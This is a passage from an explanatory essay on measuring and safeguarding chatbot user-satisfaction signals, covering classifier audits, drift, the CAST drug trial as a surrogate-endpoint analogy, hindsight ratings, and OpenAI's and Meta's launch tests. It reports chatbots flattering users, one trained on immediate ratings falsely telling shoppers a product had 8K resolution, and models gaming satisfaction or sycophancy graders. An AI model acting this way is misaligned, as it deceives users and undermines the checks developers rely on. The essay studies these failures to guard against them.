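Old error rates can still be used when the share of satisfied users changes, as long as the classifier misjudges satisfied and dissatisfied users at the same rates as before. In one test, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured a judge's error rates on samples containing more or fewer good answers than the data to be assessed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average, whereas the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points. Training against the classifier, however, changes its error rates because the training favors replies that the classifier overrates.

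A judge's error rates can also differ between models when nobody has trained against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this with two small models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. But when another language model, Mistral Large, marked the answers, its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

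Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from more than 60 points behind to more than 50 points ahead. The formula divides by J, so it magnifies every small error when J is close to zero.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be due to chance. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On math questions, the two models were practically tied and their values of J were close enough to pass, but the shared correction put Gemma about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. These judges were also marking answers that could be checked against an answer key, which doesn't exist for satisfaction.

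### Auditing a new version

A developer therefore has to measure the classifier's errors again for each new version:

1. Draw random samples of conversations with the old and the new version from the same days, with enough from each type of use, such as coding, advice and companionship, to analyze them separately.
2. Have people label the samples afresh without telling them which version wrote the replies or what the classifier said. They should record whether the user seemed satisfied and, separately, whether the replies served the user well.
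3. Compute sensitivity and specificity for each version and type of use, with margins of error, and correct the classifier's figures with them.
4. Weeks or months later, compare the labels and scores with what happened to the users.

The conversations have to be real ones between users and the new model. Rerunning old prompts through the new model is easier, but the user's recorded reaction was to the old reply. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) makes this point about logs that mark each answer as resolved or unresolved. If the answer changes, the mark no longer applies, so a fixed set of logs can't give an unbiased score for a revised model.

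Separate figures for each type of use matter because an average can hide a failure. If specificity is 0.90 for nine tenths of dissatisfied users and 0.40 for the tenth who came for companionship, the average is 0.85. But the classifier would mistake six in ten of the dissatisfied companionship users for satisfied ones.

The labeling is expensive. With 1,000 labeled conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 4.3 points, barely small enough to detect the five-point fall in the example. Detecting a fall of that size within each type of use would take about 1,000 labels per version for each type.

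The classifier can help to stretch the labels. The method that did best in Fiedler's comparisons, called PPI++, starts from the labels on the new model's own output and adjusts them:

estimate = satisfied share in the labeled sample + λ × (classifier's share in all traffic − classifier's share in the sample)

Suppose the labelers find 53 percent of users satisfied, and the classifier reports 63 percent for the same conversations and 65 percent for all traffic, which suggests that users in the sample were slightly less satisfied than users overall. For the error rates in the example, the best value of λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 53 + 0.6 × 2, or about 54 percent. With plenty of unlabeled traffic, 1,000 labels used in this way give an estimate about as precise as 1,500 labels used alone. As the classifier gets worse, λ shrinks toward zero and the estimate depends increasingly on the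 human labels alone. In biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 15 points. When a judge is that poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever estimate looks most favorable.

Many published validations are much less thorough than such an audit. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests a sentiment score for programmers' messages against thumbs ratings, but only 32 messages had both. The association was statistically significant and equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers also checked 50 messages in each category by hand. This is a reasonable start for a score used to find conversations worth reading, but much too little for one used as a reward or to make a launch decision. There are also too few messages to estimate separate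 error rates for several versions and types of use.

Labelers may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, since both read the same words. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model scored users' satisfaction with individual replies, and human reviewers agreed with it in more than 87 percent of cases. But the reviewers treated thanks as a sign of satisfaction and words like "no" or "don't" as a sign of dissatisfaction, much as a classifier would, so a polite but disappointed user could have misled both.

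Good agreement on single replies also doesn't guarantee that a classifier measures satisfaction well over whole conversations. Annotators gave 112 of the coding conversations an overall satisfaction score, and language models tended to score the same conversations higher. Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary. They also warn that scores based on what users write can miss users who give up and leave.

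Asking some of the users themselves, soon after the conversation, gives better evidence of what they felt. But those who answer may not be typical of users, and they don't yet know how the advice turned out. So in the fourth step, a developer could check whether a booking existed or whether code was still in use, and ask people a few months later whether they would take the same advice again.

### A better marker and more deaths

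Medicine has the same problem. Trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, an earlier event that they believe leads to the outcome they care about. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as an example that works. Lowering it doesn't make patients feel better, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke, so a new drug for high blood pressure only needs to lower it.

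Premature heartbeats seemed to be another good surrogate, because people who have many of them after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a trial, known as CAST, that tested whether suppressing these beats would improve survival. The researchers gave patients one of three drugs. If the drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, they randomly assigned that patient to continue with it or take a placebo.

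After an average of ten months, 8.3 percent of patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (63 of 755), compared with 3.5 percent on placebo (26 of 743), according to Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The monitors worked, and the drugs had reduced premature beats in every patient in the comparison, but the drugs also did harm that the count didn't record. After training, a thumbs classifier can likewise count approval correctly while the model earns that approval in a way that hurts people.

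The comparison also shows that establishing a surrogate takes experiments as well as observation. The link between premature beats and death came from observing patients, much as the link between heart reactions and retention came from observing users. Blood pressure had stronger support because researchers had changed it with drugs in trials and then counted heart attacks and strokes. To get similar support for a satisfaction signal, a developer would have to randomly assign users to versions trained with different emphasis on the signal, then measure how those users fare months later. Meta did the first half when it randomly assigned users to versions with three different weights on heart reactions, but it published no later outcomes.

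A chatbot's effects are harder to judge than a heart drug's. Researchers may disagree about whether a user is better off for having left a job or a partner, while a death is unambiguous. They would have to agree in advance on which outcomes count.

CAST's results are also easy to apply too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied them to many kinds of heart patients who differed from the high-risk group in the trial. We should be similarly careful about generalizing from Meta's experience. It shows that heart reactions can stop indicating satisfaction when a general-purpose chatbot is trained on them, but a signal such as whether code passes its tests and stays in use could remain much more reliable under training.

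### The interaction-quality classifier in ChatGPT's logs

In the best-known published trend in chatbot satisfaction, Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ratio of good to bad interactions rose from about three to more than four between late 2024 and July 2025. The ratio excludes interactions that their classifier labeled unknown. Nobody reported using this classifier as a reward or to select a model, so it may have had only the third kind of exposure. But ChatGPT's models had learned from users' ratings, and someone who presses thumbs-up is also likely to type thanks.

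Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers on 149 conversations from the public WildChat collection, according to a review of their methods on the Thoughtful Technologist blog. The human annotators agreed about interaction quality only slightly more than chance would produce. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.13 would mean they agreed in 56.5 percent of cases. Kappa was higher, at 0.46, for the topic of a conversation.

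Nobody can estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity well from labels this inconsistent, because it is unclear which annotator it should match. Random errors matter less for a trend over a million conversations than for a single conversation, since they partly average out. But that helps only if the errors stay the same from month to month, and 149 conversations from another service can't show whether they do. The researchers also compared the classifier with ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings, which tests whether two signs of approval agree. They didn't disclose the classifier's prompt, so outsiders can't repeat the test on newer models.

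The growth of self-expression, the best-rated kind of use, explains at most part of the rise. If its ratio had stayed at seven and the ratio for all other messages had stayed at 2.7, self-expression would have had to grow from about 14 to 48 percent of the judged messages to raise the overall ratio from three to four. Chatterji and colleagues describe self-expression as a relatively small share of use.

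A modest change in the classifier's errors could have had the same effect. A ratio of three means that 75 percent of judged interactions are good, and a ratio of four means 80 percent. If the classifier had been perfect at first and later mistook one bad interaction in five for a good one, the share would have risen from 75 to 80 percent with no change in users' satisfaction. The classifier might make such errors if a friendlier model drew politer complaints.

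Users may also have been more satisfied because ChatGPT flattered them more. For the last months of the rise, its default model was the late March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. Better answers probably contributed as well, since the models were improving at math, science and coding, but the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

The trend does show that users' next messages contained more approval relative to complaint. It is useful for ruling out a large and obvious decline in how people received ChatGPT's answers. To use it as evidence of better answers, OpenAI would need to compare the same kinds of request over time and have people label samples from each model version without knowing the date. It would also need a way to count people who never wrote back, because a user whose problem is solved at once may not send another message for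 the classifier to label.

### Drift without optimization

A classifier can lose accuracy even if nobody trains or selects a model with it, because the people who use the chatbot change. ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, but by mid-2025 the gender gap had narrowed sharply. Use was growing faster in lower-income countries, and messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total.

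A classifier might have a sensitivity of 0.85 for established users and 0.70 for newcomers, who write more tersely and seldom say thank you. If 60 percent of each group is satisfied and specificity is 0.90 for both, the classifier labels 55 percent of established users and 46 percent of newcomers as satisfied. If newcomers then grow from a tenth of all users to half, the overall figure falls from about 54 to 50.5 percent, although nobody has become less satisfied.

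The people who leave ratings can change too. Sharma and colleagues found that among Claude conversations with a thumbs rating, the share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to those models. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have started trusting AI with more personal matters. A classifier trained on the 2024 ratings would be scoring conversations from a different mix of people and problems a year later.

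A new interface can also change what users' behavior indicates about their satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested two fixed rules for inferring satisfaction from behavior on a search engine that had added AI-written summaries. Both rules predicted users' own ratings less well than a model that used both the behavior and the summary's content. The researchers also kept all of each user's queries in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a classifier can score well by recognizing how particular people rate, and then do worse on new users.

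Drift can be fast. Nie and colleagues collected annotators' preferences in batches and tested each reward model on later ones. The model trained on data up to September 23, 2024 chose the preferred reply 72.5 percent of the time on the September 23 batch, but only 57.2 percent on the October 18 batch. For choices made during live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, about the same as guessing.

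Accuracy then stayed about the same for the next two batches, so it wasn't declining gradually. Preferences seem to have differed between batches, and retraining the model on a new batch restored its accuracy on that batch. The annotation guidelines had hardly changed, so they probably weren't the cause. Meta was also releasing new versions of its chatbot during those months, and optimization may have caused part of the loss of accuracy.

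A developer can separate drift from the effects of training by keeping a small random group of users on an old version. If the classifier's figure for that group falls by four points while the figure for everyone else stays level, the users or their habits have probably changed, and the new model has gained four points relative to the old one. Fresh labels from both groups would show whether users were more satisfied with the new model or the classifier only overestimated their satisfaction more than it did with the old one.

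## Safeguards and what each one costs

Users know things about their own needs that no annotator can, so a developer may want to keep learning from their approval despite the risks. The safeguards range from giving the signal less influence in training to keeping it out of training altogether, and each has drawbacks.

### Lower weights and shorter training

The simplest safeguard is to put a small weight on the satisfaction signal. Han and colleagues found that trying different weights on hearts and comparing the results was an effective way to limit overoptimization. They thought the smaller of their two weights struck "a healthy balance". Each version took 256 high-end graphics processors one to two days to train, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, and a developer must repeat that training for every weight it compares.

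A smaller weight doesn't reduce every side effect in proportion. Meta's smaller weight produced about a third of the larger one's gain in hearts and a little over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, but safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the larger weight. These differences may be partly due to chance.

A small weight can also have a large effect. When a developer adds scores together, each score's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the score varies between replies. Suppose approval scores typically differ by 2 points and helpfulness scores by 0.1. With weights of 0.1 on approval and 0.9 on helpfulness, approval contributes a difference of 0.2 and helpfulness only 0.09, so approval usually determines which reply scores higher overall. Approval's relative influence can also grow during training without any change to the weights, because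 helpfulness scores vary less once nearly all the replies are helpful.

Stopping training early also limits overoptimization, but the approval score can't show when to stop. The developer must therefore measure benefit separately at several points during training, for example with fresh human labels.

### A floor under helpfulness

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for poor help. Suppose a developer has to choose between two responses:

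| Response | Helpfulness | Approval | 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

B has the higher weighted sum. With these weights, one point of approval makes up for a loss of about 0.43 points of helpfulness. If the developer instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.7 and compares approval only among the responses that meet this minimum, B is excluded and A wins.

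However, helpfulness above the 0.7 floor doesn't affect which response is chosen. Picking by approval selects a response that scores 0.71 on helpfulness and 0.9 on approval over one that scores 0.95 and 0.8. A developer can avoid this by using the weighted sum to choose among the responses that pass the floor. The floor also has to apply to each response, because in an average, excellent coding answers can make up for bad advice to lonely people.

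Han and colleagues suggested such a rule but didn't test it. They expected it to allow a goodbye when the user wants to end the conversation and to prevent pointless goodbyes. Meta might have trouble applying it, because the researchers also found that each reward model needed prompts like those it was trained on. A floor would require the helpfulness model to judge the companionable chats that get hearts, where it may be less reliable. As with filtering by a judge model, any response the helpfulness model wrongly approves gets through, and training will make such responses more common.

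The best evidence for floors comes from a related problem, safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within the limits of its safety policy. Earlier models had learned either to help fully or to refuse. OpenAI reports that the new approach made answers both safer and substantially more helpful, including in controlled internal experiments. This supports the general design, but the floor was safety and the quantity being maximized was helpfulness, so it doesn't show that a floor would keep a signal like hearts in check. The limits also didn't always hold. GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of prohibited content, though OpenAI judged the failures in one of them to be of low severity.

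### Asking after the outcome is known

People often rate a chatbot's advice by how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested showing evaluators the consequences of the advice before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulated them.

The two kinds of rating average the value of the user's choice over different beliefs about the world:

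immediate rating: what the user believes after talking to the chatbot

hindsight rating: what the simulator believes without having seen the conversation

Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and a television has a 20 percent chance of having it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot gives the true odds, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it claims the television is certain to be 8K, the customer buys it, expects a value of 1 and rates the chatbot highly. Judged in hindsight, that purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the honest answer scores higher.

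Even if the simulator is somewhat wrong and puts the chance at 40 percent, the purchase is worth −0.2 and the chatbot still loses reward by lying. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to mislead the user about outcomes, because nothing it tells the user affects the simulator. But the simulator's own errors can still produce a false rating. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, the purchase appears to be worth 0.2, and the chatbot earns a reward for selling it. A chatbot could therefore learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

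In the main experiment, the chatbot advised simulated shoppers who each had a requirement. Only the chatbot could see a table of three products' features. The shopper asked questions, then bought one product or none. Another language model compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after receiving the outcome of the purchase, and its choices supplied 10,000 training examples. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who bought a suitable product for $500 when the cheapest suitable one was $400 scored 0.8.

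Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. In one case where no product had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings answered that two did, and the model trained on hindsight ratings correctly answered that none did. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

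They then tested the shopping models on 200 people, about 100 for each model. Participants received a requirement, chose questions to ask, read answers generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
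|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are so close that the difference could easily be chance. An A/B test that collected only those ratings would have shown no clear difference between the models, although most buyers who used one of them wanted to return what they bought. First ratings had no detectable correlation with utility for that model, but they had a clear one for the model trained on hindsight. This is direct evidence from real people that ratings can stop reflecting utility when a model is trained to earn them, though the ratings used in training came from language models.

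Shopping for a product with a listed feature is an easy case for hindsight because the outcome is quick, unambiguous and simple to work out from a table. Participants were also told which requirement to meet. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages may need more elaborate simulation. A simulator could plausibly predict that a café without money for its deposit will get into trouble, but it would have more difficulty predicting whether someone will be glad in a year to have left a partner.

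The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. On a public benchmark, the average score for avoiding made-up facts was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight. The sycophancy rate hardly changed, from 68.5 percent for the original model to 70.0 percent with immediate ratings and 66.7 percent with hindsight. Learning to describe products truthfully evidently didn't teach the model to disagree with users.

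A developer could ask real users to rate the advice weeks later instead of using a simulator. The ratings would then be based on users' actual experience rather than predictions, but many people wouldn't answer, and those who never discovered that the advice was bad would still rate it well.

### Long-term satisfaction and return visits

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It didn't define the term, which could mean whether people say they are still satisfied when asked later, or whether they come back.

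The case for measuring return visits is that they depend on more than whether a conversation was pleasant, because people who have acted on bad advice have a reason to leave. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because someone whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing. When it made this argument in August 2025, the company also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, which a business that measured success by time spent would have little reason to do.

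The objection to using return visits as a measure is that people also return out of habit or dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have stopped calling their friends looks the same in the usage figures as someone who has found a good tutor. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew also brought people back more often. Nobody has published an estimate of how many return visits reflect dependence, so a company can't simply subtract them.

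The pressure to raise return visits has reportedly reached training. According to The Decoder, citing The Information, OpenAI was prioritizing engagement measures during post-training to get people to log in every day instead of weekly or monthly. The article connects this with ChatGPT's tendency to offer several follow-up suggestions after a single request, and it mentions objections inside the company. This account is second-hand, and some follow-up suggestions are useful. But if the account is right, the target was how often people log in, which is further from benefit than OpenAI's stated goal of people leaving "having done what you came for".

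Return visits are hard to train on, even if a company trusts them. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, and signals that don't depend on particular responses, can be much harder to model. If a new user receives 20 replies on the first day and comes back the next week, the record doesn't show which replies mattered. The effects are also small. If 30 percent of new users normally stay, reliably detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 33,000 users per version, and detecting a rise of a tenth of a point takes more than 3 million.

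Meta's measure of retention takes up to 14 days to collect. If a developer with a training cycle as short as Cursor's waited 14 days, its data would come from a model 67 versions old. The developer could instead train a classifier to predict retention from the conversation, but it would then be optimizing a quick proxy again, with the same risks.

Surveys sent a few weeks after a conversation are less affected by habit, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still answer that it is bad for them. The responses are too few and too slow to guide each training step, so the surveys work better as an occasional check on a model than as a reward.

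### Behavior tests that can stop a launch

A separate test can catch harm that user approval signals miss, if the company is willing to act on the result. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. Its later system cards show how it measured some of these problems, both offline and in live traffic.

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to a fixed set of ChatGPT-like messages for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found sycophancy less common with the faster model than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. On the fixed set, the faster model's score was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's, so the two methods roughly agreed.

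OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the test results, the model could have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader detects, just as a model can learn to score well on a satisfaction classifier. OpenAI doesn't explain how separate the training and test graders were. Users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold suggest that its manner did change, but a developer that trains against sycophancy still needs a second test that wasn't used in training.

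Later OpenAI cards apply similar methods to other behavior. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports tests in which simulated users push the model toward harmful replies over long conversations. The table compares each model with its predecessor.

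| Model and behavior | Offline result | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, faster model: sycophancy | 64% lower | 69% to 75% lower |
| GPT-5.1 Instant: emotional reliance | slightly worse | worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking: emotional reliance | slightly worse | better, with high confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: replies about self-harm | acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1% | no increase in bad replies observed |

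OpenAI released all four. In the last offline result, unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, although these conversations are deliberately difficult and the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the tests disagreed. That may have been reasonable, since live traffic shows what happens to users. But when the harm is rare, failing to see an increase is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI warns that the live measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide error bars for this reason. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, detecting a 20 percent increase takes about 430,000 graded replies per version.

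Whether a new model looks acceptable also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August one. A company that accepts a slight decline from the latest version each time can end up with a model far worse than the one it started with. A fixed minimum score would prevent this. OpenAI described its sycophancy tests for GPT-5 without giving a score that would have stopped the release. A company can also measure a problem and launch anyway. xAI released Grok 4.1 with roughly three times the sycophancy rate of Grok 4.

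For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used past traffic to estimate before release how often the model would produce prohibited content. Its earlier research found that such estimates could predict whether very large increases would occur. The estimates are less precise than live measurements because traffic changes and developers can't fully reconstruct the circumstances of a real conversation. A similar method for sycophancy might catch a large increase like the one in April 2025 but miss a slow drift toward flattery.

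Strict tests can also reject good models. If a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a good model will fail at least one of them 64 percent of the time. Someone then has to rerun the failed tests, raise the thresholds or use judgment, and each of those gives a company in a hurry a chance to explain away a real problem. The tests also cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace people who talk to the model and report that something feels wrong.

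### Using the logs to find faults

The most cautious option is to use feedback only to choose which conversations to review. OpenAI wrote after the April update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and developers can find out what went wrong without rewarding the model for avoiding thumbs-down.

OpenAI's card for the August 2026 update describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The company removed identifying details and used the conversations to test new models. A grading model with web access then checked the claims in each new model's answers. A user who flags a correct answer as false adds a useless item to such a test, but doesn't teach the model to agree.

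GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than its predecessor on these conversations. Choosing questions that an older model had failed would produce some improvement by itself, since a model that errs half the time on a question will often get it right on a second try. But Sol improved by about the same amount on two other sets of questions that OpenAI hadn't chosen from users' complaints, so selection probably explains little of the gain.

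This works well for facts because a grader can check them independently. When a user complains that an answer was too harsh, a person has to decide whether the harshness was justified. A careful reviewer who looked into the café owner's first thumbs-down would have found a correct warning about her budget. The right response would have been to let the chatbot keep giving such warnings and, at most, improve how it phrased them.

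Human review is expensive. If a service receives 100,000 thumbs-down ratings a week and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 200 full-time staff. Two people could review a random sample of 1,000 a week, which will usually reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. Reviewers would also read conversations that users may have thought were private.

Complaints lead reviewers only to faults that users noticed and disliked. To find conversations like the second café one, which received a heart and warm thanks, reviewers also have to read some that users liked and some that they never rated. This gives up the main advantage of satisfaction signals, which is that developers can use them to improve a model at enormous scale without anyone reading the conversations.

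### What OpenAI and Meta have disclosed

OpenAI has continued to train on some user signals. When it launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, a system that sends each request to a faster or a more thorough model. OpenAI said it continuously trained this router on when users switched models, how often they preferred its responses, and whether answers were correct. Training the router on approval is less risky than training the chat model on it, because the router only chooses between existing models and can't make either of them more flattering. But it could still learn to send people to whichever model flatters them more.

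OpenAI has disclosed much less about the chat models themselves. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain the change. Its card for the August 2026 update says that the training data includes information that users "provide or generate", and describes filters for personal information. In describing the training, OpenAI doesn't mention whether thumbs ratings serve as a reward or how much weight they have.

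Han and colleagues are unusually open about the weights, drawbacks and failures in Meta's research on hearts. They say that they analyzed conversations without identifying details under the service's terms of use, and that an internal review found minimal risk. They don't say whether Meta later released either of the versions trained on hearts to all its users.
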